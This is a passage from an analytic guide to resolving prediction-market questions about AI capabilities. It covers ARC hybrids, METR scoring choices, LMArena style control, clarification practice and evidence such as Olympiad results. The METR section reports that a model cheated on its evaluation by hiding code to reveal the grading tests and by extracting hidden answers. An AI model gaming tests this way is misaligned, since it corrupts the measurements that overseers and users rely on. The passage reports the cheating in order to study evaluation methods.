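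Ryan Greenblatt then reported 50 per cent on the public test set. His script had GPT-4o write around 8,000 small programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. The script then selected programs by whether they gave the right results on the examples. It could do this without knowing the answer to the puzzle because the examples come with their solutions.

Sampling on this scale can turn a very unreliable model into a good solver. Suppose each program independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A single try almost always fails, but the chance that at least one of 8,000 is right is 1 − 0.999^8000, or more than 99.9 per cent. The script still has to pick out the right program, which it can do using the examples.

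The main critic of a YES ruling called the work impressive but thought the script had solved ARC with ChatGPT's help. He would have accepted detailed instructions, puzzles converted to text and further tries after an explanation of the mistakes. He objected to the thousands of samples, the automatic selection, and a second stage in which the script showed the model where its best programs had gone wrong and prompted it for 3,000 more. A human had also written separate handling for puzzles whose grids changed size. Another trader replied that neither the script nor the model could have reached this score alone, and leaned towards YES, perhaps with a partial payout. The critic said ARC's public leaderboard had ChatGPT at 9 per cent and a hybrid system at 42 per cent.

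The market creator said he was following that leaderboard, which accepted hybrid solutions. This gave him a usable rule, but the original description did not mention the leaderboard or hybrid solutions, and some traders wanted him to cancel the market.

Both readings were reasonable. The critic's is more natural if the price is meant to show how well GPT-4 reasons, and the creator's is better if it is meant to show what a skilled programmer can build with GPT-4. One sentence in the description could have settled the matter, such as "Software may choose among any number of the model's answers, provided that no human does." Traders had a smaller dispute over the threshold, because the title required more than 50 per cent and the text at least 50, and Greenblatt's score met only the text's threshold.

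A question that covers several models can be impossible to resolve even when nobody combines them. The question about text-based tasks was to resolve YES if there was a task that most humans could solve and no LLM could, and NO if at least one LLM could solve every task that most humans could. Suppose most humans can solve only two tasks, and one model can solve only the first while another can solve only the second. The YES condition fails because each task can be solved by some model, and the NO condition fails because no single model can solve both, so the resolver has no rule to apply.

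Some products already combine several models. CSET's *Worth Knowing* notes that what OpenAI calls GPT-5 is "not a single model" but a system of models for different purposes. A ban on combinations would exclude such a product unless the question's author makes an exception for whatever the developer combines to produce a single reply.

### The scoring rule

METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a task a model can handle. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs:

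| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

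METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, which keeps the figure comparable with those for earlier models. This may understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it leaves no data for several long tasks, which matter most at this level, and makes the interval extremely wide. Counting them as successes gives credit for a skill that the tasks were not meant to measure.

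A bet that Sol's horizon would exceed 24 hours would resolve NO under the first treatment and YES under the others. The bet's author would have had to name METR's standard method and say whether the point estimate decides, since the interval around 11.3 hours extends to 40. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) led with the range instead of a single number. A careful author would also say what happens if the evaluator publishes a figure but does not consider it robust.

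An author can avoid many of these decisions by adopting somebody else's leaderboard. The resolver then only has to read a table and needs no access to the models. Polymarket, for example, used LMArena to settle its monthly contracts on which company had the best AI model. The August 2025 contract used the scores "with the style control off", according to the copy of its terms on Struct. This setting mattered a great deal when GPT-5 came out on 7 August.

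Style control corrects for voters' tendency to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, sets out the method. The ordinary score gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the probability of A beating B is 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB)). Style control adds γz to βA − βB, where z measures the difference in style and γ measures how much voters care about it. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. The method also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists, but length has the largest effect.

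In an invented example, Model A's answers are one and a half times as long as B's, so z is 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2. A wins 55 per cent of the votes, which corresponds to a gap in strength of about 0.2. If γ is 1.5, style contributes 0.3 to the gap, leaving −0.1 without it. With style control on, A would therefore be expected to win about 47.5 per cent of the votes against B, which puts B ahead. Li and colleagues caution that the adjustment is observational. Longer answers may also be better answers, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality.

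Readers of the blog post *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* worked out what this meant for the contract. With style control off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1471 points and GPT-5 had 1462. On the usual scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of comparisons. Google's odds jumped from about 25 per cent to about 80 per cent when GPT-5 came out, although Google had released nothing better. CSET reported that GPT-5 had taken the top spot on LMArena in every category, almost certainly referring to the ranking with style control on. So the favourite in the contract depended on a display setting, at least in the days after the release.

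The blogger had thought the jump meant traders expected Gemini 3 that month. The terms were clear, but the title suggested that the market would identify the best AI model, and people who saw only the title and the price drew the wrong conclusion. Traders put $7.5 million into the August contracts, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*.

Google's lead was not safe either, because the contract covered any model a company had on the leaderboard. LMArena added three more versions of GPT-5 on 15 August, each at the highest reasoning setting, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A tie would have gone to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so OpenAI had to finish ahead of Google to win.

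Polymarket turned style control on for its September contract, which appears in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, and put the setting in the contract's title. The August contract had style control off, so a chart joining the two months' prices would have combined two different measures. By May 2026, a daily contract reproduced in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* had the setting off again. It also specified which column to read and the order of the tie-breaks, and put every unlisted model under "Other".

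### A vague question, rewritten

Suppose someone asks, "Will OpenAI's next model be able to solve Lonpos pyramids by the middle of 2027?" and mainly wants to know what a paying customer could get from the model. A version of the question that fixes all five choices might read as follows.

Title: Will OpenAI's next flagship model solve at least six of ten new Lonpos pyramids in ChatGPT by 30 June 2027?

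1. Tools: The model may use any tool that ChatGPT offers, including web search and code.
2. Availability: The question covers the first model that OpenAI releases in 2027 and describes in its announcement as its most capable. By 31 May 2027, any adult in the United States must be able to use it in ChatGPT immediately, on a plan that costs no more than $200 a month. Waitlists, closed betas and releases to selected organisations do not count.
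3. Settings: The tester selects the highest reasoning setting in the menu, switches memory off and starts a new conversation for each puzzle. The prompt consists of a photograph and a fixed text of under 300 words, published with this question. The text asks for the answer layer by layer, with one letter for each bead.
4. Combinations: Whatever ChatGPT does to produce a single reply counts as the model's work, unless the app states that another model replied. In that case the tester runs the puzzle once more, and a second switch counts as a failure. The tester may not use scripts or combine replies.
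5. Scoring: A named tester with no stake builds ten complete pyramids, removes all but three pieces from each, and keeps the puzzles private until the test. The model gets one attempt at each. An answer succeeds if it places every missing piece without gaps or overlaps. Refusals count as failures, and the tester repeats any attempt that a network error cuts short. Six or more successes mean YES, and fewer mean NO.
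6. Fallback: If no model meets the availability rule by 31 May, or the tester does not finish by 30 June, the question is void.

Allowing code means a YES would reveal little about unaided reasoning. An author who cares about that should require API access with no tools attached, and accept that the question may go void if OpenAI offers the model only in its app. Starting from complete pyramids guarantees that every puzzle has a solution, and keeping the pyramids private prevents the model from finding the answers online. The Project Euler question guarded against this in a similar way, using only problems that came out after the model. It relied on the first public report of a test, which stops people from waiting for a result they like but lets a careless tester decide the outcome. Naming the tester in advance avoids both problems.

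The fallback also changes what the price means. Suppose traders see a 60 per cent chance of public access in time, and a 90 per cent chance that the model passes if access comes. If the question resolved NO without access, a YES share would again be worth only 0.54. If the question is voided instead, buyers get their money back in the other 40 per cent of cases, so the fair price is 0.90. This is much closer to what the author wanted to know, although it applies only to models OpenAI chooses to release.

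## What a market creator's clarification can and cannot change

Even if a question settles all five choices, a case its author did not foresee will probably come up. Someone gets a result in an unexpected way, or the developer changes the product, and traders ask how the criteria apply. The market creator answers with a clarification, which is a statement, made after the question opens, of how its criteria will be read. Traders have already bet by then, so almost any answer helps some of them and hurts others.

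### Who may clarify

Manifold lets creators resolve their own markets using their own judgement, and its moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that prove too vague or that events make unworkable, and should not exploit loopholes in their own markets. Only moderators and staff can void a market.

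A Manifold clarification often begins as a reply in the comments and may then appear in the description as a dated update. For example, the 25 July 2024 update to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records a title change from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". An earlier update had already listed 2025 as a qualifying year, so the change only made the title match the existing rules.

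On Polymarket, only the company can clarify a market. When something unforeseen happens, it may add a note called "Additional context" to the market's rules, as Polymarket's *How are markets clarified* explains, and traders can request one in its Discord chat. The rules take precedence over the title. If a market is disputed, holders of a digital token settle it by voting on the outcome through a system called UMA, even when the company has issued a note. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, part of a handbook that appears to be unofficial, reports that UMA voters have sometimes gone against a clarification but now normally follow it. Polymarket can issue a clarification at any time before the market resolves, even during a vote. In rare cases it announces in advance that it will issue none, as it did for a market on whether Joe Biden had been senile.

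Metaculus gives question authors less freedom than Manifold does. Its staff and volunteer Community Moderators moderate its content. Manifold co-founder James Grugett contrasts Metaculus with his own site, where anyone can open a question without a moderator's approval. Checking a question before it opens can catch some gaps when fixing them doesn't yet disadvantage anyone.

Detailed contract rules leave less to clarify, but a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely the criteria are to depart from the question in the headline. The commenter's example is a contract titled "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" on Kalshi, a real-money exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Someone who trades based on such a title may lose under rules that were never ambiguous,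 and no clarification can fairly help them.

### Manifold's automatic summaries

Manifold has an AI tool that adds dated summaries of creators' comments to the market's description, each labelled "AI summary of creator comment". This helps traders who don't read the whole discussion, as long as the tool selects the right comments and summarises them accurately.

In February 2025 a user called FranklinBaldo ran a small test of the first condition. He opened a Manifold market, *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*, on the share of his own comments there that the tool would convert, and promised not to bet. The market resolved at 50 per cent. He seems to have posted four comments, two of which became updates, and a sample of four is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 93 per cent. The content of the comments is more informative. Both updates covered how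 the market would resolve, while the two skipped comments were a promise to answer relevant questions and an explanation of payouts, so the tool did not miss a ruling in this test.

The Lonpos pyramid question shows that a summary can omit an important part of a clarification. When asked about web search, the creator had said the model could use solutions it found online as guidance for working out how to solve the puzzle. The Manifold summary allows searching but doesn't mention guidance, and it requires the model to generate solutions "independently". A trader who read only the summary might reasonably think that a model would fail if it studied examples online. The summary also gives the maximum prompt length as 300 words, whereas the criteria require fewer than 300, so a prompt of exactly 300 words would satisfy the summary but not the criteria.

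A question can also accumulate several summaries. The Manifold description of a question that ranks puzzles gained two on 23 November 2025, including one about how to rank challenges based on existing video games, so anyone who bet the day before had seen neither.

AI sometimes does more than summarise. In Manifold's *OpenAI (props)*, a collection of predictions about the company, an AI looks up current information, clarifies the criteria when traders ask, and resolves the predictions. Manifold also has a button that generates description text, and its *Should LLM generated market description text be clearly labeled?* asks users whether such text needs a label. A label would help in a dispute, because text the creator did not write is weak evidence of what the creator meant.

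### Filling a gap, choosing a reading, changing the terms

Creators use the word "clarification" for three different acts. They may fill a gap where the criteria do not address a point at all, or choose between two readings that the text fairly supports. They may also change terms that were already clear. Four tests help to tell these acts apart:

| Test | Filling a gap | Choosing between fair readings | Changing the terms |
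|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Does not address the point | Supports both answers | Already gives the opposite answer |
| Stated purpose | Should guide the answer | Can break the tie | Cannot justify the change after people have bet |
| What traders were told earlier | Usually nothing | An earlier answer should stand | Usually the opposite |
| Whether the creator holds shares | Disclose the holding | Let somebody neutral choose | Irrelevant, since the change is unfair either way |

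Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* is about puzzles in which a model applies fixed rules to a string of symbols. A reply to one trader, apparently from the creator, seems to have filled a gap in the question by specifying how GPT-5 would be prompted. The prompt would be the text of the puzzle image, and GPT-5 would have to solve the problem from the description and one example. Another trader had given GPT-4 the same problem with simpler symbols and a few helpful instructions, and it had made only one mistake, so the wording of the prompt might have decided the result.

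Polymarket offered a contract on what Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, would say at a press conference. One option was "Step/Stepping Down", and traders wondered whether any use of the word "step" would count. Polymarket ruled that only "step down" or "stepping down" would, according to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*. A literal reader could argue that any "step" should count, but traders were clearly meant to bet on talk of resignation, not on a phrase like "the next step".

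The Lonpos question is harder to classify. Its criteria called for a prompt that makes a model output "a correct solution", and the creator's later comment required the model to produce ten or more on request. The comment fills a gap as a check against copying, because the criteria did not mention web search. But a model might solve one pyramid without copying and fail on the next nine. That model would meet the original criteria but not the new condition, so in its case the comment changes the terms. The creator had reserved the right to change the rules during the first three days, so even an outright change would be fair if made in that time. If the comment came later, the creator should have treated the ten solutions as evidence about copying and accepted other evidence too.

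Some questions leave the resolution almost entirely to the creator's judgement. Manifold's *Is code-davinci-002 just the largest non-GPT-4 model* was about the origins of a closed OpenAI model, and the creator promised to resolve it on reaching more than 90 per cent confidence. Traders on such a question are betting partly on how one person will judge the evidence. The creator can later explain what evidence would be convincing without changing the terms they bet on, but lowering the threshold to 60 per cent would change those terms.

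### What a clarification does to the price

Suppose a question asks whether a model will solve a set of puzzles but does not mention tools. Traders think YES is 70 per cent likely if the model may use tools and 20 per cent likely if it may not. Let w be the probability that the creator will allow them. The fair price of a YES share is then

0.70w + 0.20(1 − w)

If the share trades at 0.55, then w = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.7, which means traders put 70 per cent weight on the lenient reading.

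If the creator rules out tools, the price falls from 0.55 to 0.20, and someone with 1,000 YES shares loses 350. If the creator allows tools, the price rises to 0.70, and the same person gains 150. The chance that tools will be allowed is 70%, so the expected gain (0.7 × 150) and the expected loss (0.3 × 350) are both 105. Buyers at 0.55 paid 0.15 less than a share would be worth if tools were allowed, and that discount compensated them for the risk that the creator would rule tools out.

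Suppose instead that the criteria expressly allow tools and the share trades at 0.70, but the creator bans tools anyway. The price again falls to 0.20. The holder of 1,000 shares loses 500 this time, and got no discount for the risk because the criteria were unambiguous. This is the main reason to treat changing a term differently from interpreting one, even when the announcements look the same.

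In practice, nobody can observe w directly. The calculation requires both conditional probabilities, but a single market gives only one price. A creator who wants to learn how much tools matter can open a second question that bans tools and leave the first unchanged. Traders then price both versions, and nobody loses shares because of a ruling.

A clarification can also cost traders money because they read it late. Many markets have limit orders, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a set price. Suppose a trader has offered to buy 1,000 YES shares at 0.55, and the creator then rules out tools, which lowers the value of those shares to 0.20. The first person to see the ruling can sell shares to that trader at the old price. Polymarket recently began announcing in advance when it might issue a clarification, and in one such notice it said it would clear all orders at 2 p.m. Eastern time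 whether or not a clarification came. But Polymarket Guide reports that orders generally stay in place when a clarification is unexpected or follows a dispute.

### When the person ruling has a stake

In the tools example, a creator who owns 1,000 YES shares could change their expected value by 500 with a decision that is entirely the creator's. That amount is the number of shares times the gap between the two conditional probabilities, so it is largest on the questions where a ruling matters most. A creator also knows the ruling before anyone else and could trade on it first.

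Manifold accepts this risk openly. Grugett recalled that when Manifold started, nearly everyone thought it was crazy to let people create a market, trade in it and resolve it by their own judgement. He credits much of the site's success to this freedom, though he concedes that not every creator is perfect. It lets people ask questions that no professional exchange would bother to list, including many about AI puzzles.

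Moderators may not correct a self-serving interpretation. Under Manifold's guidelines, they should fix blatant errors but leave a ruling alone if it is defensible, "even if poorly". A creator who gains a lot from an ambiguous resolution gets the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. A repeat can lead to voiding, fines or a ban. Choosing the more profitable of two fair readings is almost by definition defensible, so a creator could probably do it once without penalty.

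Private access to a closed model makes the problem worse. If Scott Alexander's image bet had been a Manifold market, he would have seen Imagen's pictures before any trader did. Manifold normally excludes a market from its competitive leagues if only the creator and immediate friends can know the answer. Under its guidance, an exception applies if the creator stays out of the trading, gives friends no inside advantage and provides concrete evidence of a kind specified at the start. These conditions suit a creator with a contact at an AI company well, even if the market's league eligibility doesn't matter.

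The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets stricter rules for his own markets in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*. If he bets on a market before resolving it, he promises to lock its rules and give any serious dispute to a neutral third party. He stays out of markets that depend on his own judgement until the minute he resolves them. But he allows himself to buy up the last bit of value just before a definitive resolution. This doesn't change the outcome, but it takes a small profit from traders who could not know when he would act.

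Companies that run markets have interests too, even if their staff never trade. Congressional investigators subpoenaed Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, for an interview in prison, and Polymarket traders disagreed about whether this would count as testifying before Congress. The price settled around 0.50. Traders asked for certainty, but Polymarket Guide says the company worded its clarification to preserve the ambiguity and keep the market open. It also says Polymarket sometimes narrows a clarification just enough to sustain trading. The guide does not document how Polymarket reached these decisions, so its account of the motive may be an inference.

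Some traders ask for a clarification to raise the value of their own shares, because a request can make other traders think a settled reading might change. A creator should therefore check whether the criteria leave the point open, and give little weight to how many people ask.

### Three rulings on the ARC question

The 2024 market on whether GPT-4 or Claude Opus would solve half of the ARC puzzles required a public demonstration but left most of the details open. Its creator, Lonis, made three rulings in the comments, each of a different kind.

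The simplest clarification was about which puzzles to use. ARC has several sets, and the description did not specify one. When a trader asked, Lonis chose the public evaluation set. This filled a gap in a way that fit the rest of the description, which distinguished the market from the ARC Prize competition. That competition accepted only open-source models, so it made sense for the market to use a set that closed models could attempt.

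Ryan Greenblatt's result, which combined GPT-4o with a script, then forced a choice between readings. Lonis counted such hybrids because ARC's public leaderboard did. The original text slightly favours the critics, since it requires GPT-4 or Opus to do the solving. The stated purpose doesn't settle much, because the description introduced ARC as a test of intelligence rather than memorisation, and the traders disagreed about which part of the hybrid supplied the intelligence.

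One of them reasoned that a script is static, written once and run many times. If it helps a model pass, then either the script has some general intelligence, it amplifies the model's, or ARC fails to measure general intelligence. The leading critic replied that if the script had its own intelligence, the credit would go to the script and the market should resolve NO. He thought the intelligence came from the human programmer, since the script would fail on puzzles with seven-sided grids until a human extended it.

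The text and the purpose are so evenly balanced here that what traders had been told earlier should decide. One trader had relied on Lonis's earlier statement that the result would count, and reminded Lonis of it. Another urged Lonis either to keep to the original decision or to ask the moderators to void the market. Keeping to it was better, because reversing it would have punished people for believing the only person entitled to rule. But the decision appeared only in the comments, not in the description, so other people could read the criteria and buy NO in good faith without knowing about it.

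Lonis also said that the market was waiting for an update to the leaderboard. The criteria asked for a public demonstration, and Greenblatt had published his. The critic pointed out that to get onto the leaderboard, Greenblatt would have to rewrite his program for the competition site Kaggle and reduce its memory use, which might take time. Waiting for the leaderboard was reasonable if Lonis was only using it to check the claim. But if an unlisted result could never count, Lonis was adding a new condition, and YES holders would lose unless Greenblatt chose to do the extra work. The comments don't show which Lonis meant.

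Lonis liked a comment in favour of voiding the market, a trader took this as a change of mind, and Lonis had to explain that it was an accident. Traders also discussed a poll, which one of them considered compromised because people were voting with different understandings of the question. Another weakness of polls is that many voters may own shares. Meanwhile the market stood at 28 per cent on its Manifold page. That figure combined doubts about whether hybrids counted, whether the leaderboard would list Greenblatt's result, and whether another system would pass by December, and there was no way to separate them.

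### Purpose against the letter

The best argument for letting creators use discretion is that AI products change while a question is open, and the criteria cannot cover every change. Suppose a question closing on 31 December 2026 asks whether gpt-5 can solve a certain puzzle through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI removes the model from the API on 11 December. The creator can reasonably count successful runs from before the shutdown, even though nobody can repeat them, because this preserves the original test. Switching to gpt-5's successor would let testing continue, but the successor may be much stronger, so YES holders could win a bet they would have lost with gpt-5.

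Those who prefer a literal reading point out that the text is the only thing every trader could see before betting. Often only the creator knows the purpose, and the creator's memory of it may change once the results are in. Alexander, for example, probably misremembered how the robots came into his bet. Even a sincere creator can remember the purpose in a way that suits the result.

Where a market is well specified, Mowshowitz holds that "technically correct is still the best kind of correct", even if this makes winning much harder for one side. He makes an exception for rules that obviously violate the intent of the question. Where a scenario is fully ambiguous, he goes by the spirit of the question and what traders could reasonably have expected. He promises to fix mistakes and contradictions as soon as somebody points them out, but people who bet before anyone has raised the problem do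 so at their own risk. This usefully rewards traders for raising problems, but it is hard on newcomers who did not notice them.

His approach would also have required Lonis to reconcile the thresholds in the ARC market's title and description. When a trader raised the mismatch, Lonis replied only that the leaderboard update was pending. On Polymarket, the description would have automatically overridden the title. Lonis had no such rule and should have corrected whichever figure was wrong.

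Mowshowitz's division works well for closed models, with one adjustment. Because the developer can change the product at any time, even a clearly worded question may become impossible to resolve as written. The creator should then be allowed to adapt the test, keeping it as close as possible to the original, but not to replace it with one that has since become more interesting. If nothing close to the original test remains, voiding the market is fairer than substituting a different test.

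### How to issue a clarification

1. Answer early, preferably before there is any result that the answer would decide. A trial period, like the three days on the Lonpos question, lets people find problems while changes are cheap. If an answer needs thought, announce when it will come, so that traders can withdraw their standing orders.
2. Put the answer in the description with a date, and leave the old wording visible. On Manifold, compare the AI summary with the original comment and correct any differences.
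3. Give the reasons. Identify the words or the purpose that the answer relies on, and admit it if the answer changes a term. Polymarket began to publish longer clarifications with sources and reasoning in August 2025, and several users welcomed them. Others had complained about typos, wrong dates and clarifications that made little sense, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Clarification Made No Sense*.
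4. Apply the answer to every attempt, including those made before it. Otherwise two identical demonstrations could get opposite rulings because one came a day earlier. The same goes for related questions with similar wording. Polymarket's ruling that Elon Musk no longer headed the Department of Government Efficiency, for instance, could also guide its markets on when he would leave the Trump administration.
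5. Disclose any holdings and stop trading before writing the answer. A creator who owns shares should let somebody neutral choose between fair readings. Traders can disclose their interests too. On the ARC market, one of them set out the critics' case fairly and then admitted that a ruling the other way would be in their own interest.

A creator who wants to change a clear term after the trial period should open a new question instead. For the dispute over hybrids on the ARC market, a clarification that follows these steps might have looked like this:

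> I added this clarification on 20 June 2024 after a trader asked whether software may choose among GPT-4's answers. It may, provided that no human does. The criteria do not mention assistance, and ARC's public leaderboard, which I am using as a guide, accepts such systems. A result does not have to appear on the leaderboard, but I will wait up to 30 days for independent confirmation. The clarification applies to every result from 2024, including those published before today. I own no shares in this market and will not buy any.

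## Weighing evidence from people who had access

A creator who promises to wait for independent confirmation has to know what counts. Resolvers who cannot test the model themselves receive links, screenshots, company announcements and messages from people who say they got it to work, and even an honest report can mislead.

### Seven kinds of evidence

When a report from someone who had access is misleading, the cause is usually one of four problems. The tester may have reported only successes or chosen tasks that suit the model. A person or another program may have contributed to the answer without the report mentioning it. The result may come from a different version of the model than the one the question covers. Occasionally, someone fabricates the output.

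This table ranks the evidence a resolver may receive, strongest first:

| Evidence | Selection | Undisclosed help | Different version | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output that anyone can check | Likely, since failures stay hidden | Possible | Possible | Nobody can fake correctness, but authorship is easy to fake |
| Independent test through an API | Low if the tester publishes every run | Low | Low with a fixed version | Low, because others can rerun it |
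| Independent test through the app | Low if the tester publishes every run | Low from people, but the app may use tools unseen | Possible | Fairly low, though reruns may differ |
| Relayed prompts | Moderate: the outsider picks the tasks, but the go-between may pick the outputs | Possible | Possible | Depends on the go-between |
| Developer's documented result | Moderate: the developer picks the tests | Possible where the description has gaps | Possible if customers get another version | Low, because the company risks its reputation |
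| Developer's bare claim | High | Possible | Possible | Fairly low, for the same reason |
| User's screenshot | High | Possible, since earlier messages may be out of view | Possible | High, because anyone can edit an image |

A checkable output comes first because the resolver can verify the answer without trusting anyone. But it does not show who found the answer. Somebody could copy a finished Lonpos pyramid from a friend and credit a chatbot. For a question about a named model, the resolver also needs evidence of where the output came from.

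Results from relayed prompts, such as the ones a Google employee ran through Imagen, are slightly stronger evidence than a developer's documented result because an outsider chose the tasks. But a documented result with outside graders can easily be better evidence than a message from an anonymous employee.

Screenshots rank last partly because so many people can take them. If a model solves a riddle once in 10,000 attempts and 100,000 people each try it once, about ten of them will have a genuine screenshot of a success, and those are the screenshots that spread.

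Several weak reports are stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. If five strangers each get the same answer in their own accounts, that is decent evidence, but several news articles about one company announcement count as a single claim.

### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six, just enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

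Google DeepMind's grading arrangement was better, because its proofs were marked by the coordinators who also mark the students' papers, while OpenAI picked its own graders. But both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the training could check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reviewed the solutions and described all five as free of logical gaps. The marking therefore supported the two claims almost equally well.

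Neither set of graders could tell from the proofs how long a model had worked, whether it had tools, or how many drafts it had thrown away. According to Epoch AI, each model was allowed only one submission. This rules out submitting several answers and keeping the best, but a system can still write many drafts in private and submit one.

MathArena, a project that tests released models on new contest problems, did something like this openly. For each answer, it had the model write 32 solutions and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. It collected four such answers per problem, which took 128 drafts. With this method, the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the Olympiad problems and earned significant partial credit on two more.

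That result made the companies' claims easier to believe. If a public model can already do part of a task, it is not very surprising that an unreleased one does somewhat better. Epoch AI argued that the medals showed greater reliability and little new ability, since the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems had solved before. A claim to have solved the sixth problem, which every system failed to solve, would have deserved much more suspicion.

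The style of OpenAI's proofs is also weak evidence against human editing. Epoch AI found the writing oddly terse, more like a model's private notes than a finished text, and a person who had helped would probably have tidied it. An OpenAI researcher said the model at least knew it did not have the answer to the sixth problem. Epoch AI thought this plausible, but outsiders had no evidence for it beyond the researcher's statement.

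### How the Manifold question used the Olympiad

Manifold's question about whether an AI would win an Olympiad gold came from a disagreement between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2022 Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of doing so by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. The question would resolve YES "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge" that an AI had succeeded.

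This rule relied on two people who understood the subject to weigh the evidence, but an acknowledgement from Christiano would have been more informative. He had given the lower probability, so he would have been making a concession, while Yudkowsky would have been confirming his own forecast. Because a statement from either was enough, Yudkowsky could have settled the question alone, though he had less reason to be strict. The rule also did not cover silence or a partial concession. One trader worried that one of them might admit losing the bet as worded but claim to have been right in spirit.

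Traders also disagreed about whether a model built after the contest could count. One wanted to run the newly released o3-mini on the 2024 problems and count a gold if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another, Eric Neyman, pointed out that the original forecasts were about an AI built before the Olympiad it competed in. A model built afterwards may have trained on the published solutions. Christiano agreed and said he would judge only the 2025 contest, with a system built before it.

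Only the developer knows for certain when it finished building an unreleased model. The IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules Christiano's criterion partly followed, had addressed this by requiring the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. Publishing the weights in advance would have established which version was used and that it existed by then. Yudkowsky called the requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and considered only whether the technical capability existed. Without the requirement, both companies' models could count, but traders had to take the companies' word for when the models were built. Manifold managed the question itself and resolved it on 9 December 2025, almost five months after the contest.

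Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) documents an Olympiad result far better than a short announcement does. It covers a later model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which attempted the 2025 problems four times. The company averaged the scores, and independent experts marked the answers against reference solutions. The company also discloses that it left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the Olympiad comparison because the model returned empty responses, and that most of the other rival figures came from the rivals themselves. For a resolver who wants a success rate, this is better evidence than one submission in July. The result would still fail Christiano's test, because the problems had been public for months.

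### The o3 discrepancies

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had scored 25 per cent on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" (International Mathematical Olympiad), according to the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it, and it scored about 10 per cent.

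Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the earlier ARC test with coloured grids, fell too. In December, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, which scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation. The released o3 scored 53 per cent at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for use in products. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, so OpenAI could not have made up the higher scores, but even an accurate independent test can measure a system that customers never get.

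Two measurements published under the same model name can differ widely. OpenAI reported that the smaller o3-mini, when given a tool for running Python code, solved over 32 per cent of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI measured 11 per cent. On a few hundred problems, chance typically moves such scores by two or three points, so it cannot explain a gap of 21 points.

To explain the discrepancy, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation, or tested on a different set of problems, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods. Glazer later wrote that OpenAI's results relied on far longer reasoning time than users could get. A commenter who had written problems for the benchmark came to think that OpenAI had tested its best internal version and that Epoch AI had tested the public one.

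The scores by tier suggest that a general handicap does not fully explain the gap between the two figures. In OpenAI's results, o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest tier (28 per cent) as on the whole set, while Epoch AI found it much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Neither pattern proves an error, but a resolver should not treat the two figures as repeat measurements of the same thing.

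None of this shows that OpenAI reported a false number, and a question about the best FrontierMath score of any OpenAI system by the end of 2024 could fairly resolve at 25 per cent.

FrontierMath scores were also a weaker guide to other mathematical ability than people had expected. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, tried o3-mini in the ordinary chat interface. As far as the author knew, the model could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. It repeatedly failed a puzzle about a jumping grasshopper that five Hungarian eighth- and ninth-grade pupils had solved. Olympiad problems require a proof, rather than the number or other short expression that answers a FrontierMath problem. The author acknowledged that OpenAI's methods might have drawn out more ability, but a high score on one test is poor evidence of ability on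 the other.

### Proofs from a model that outsiders cannot use

In autumn 2026, OpenAI published a large amount of mathematics from an internal model that the public could not try. Proofs suit this situation well because their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them.

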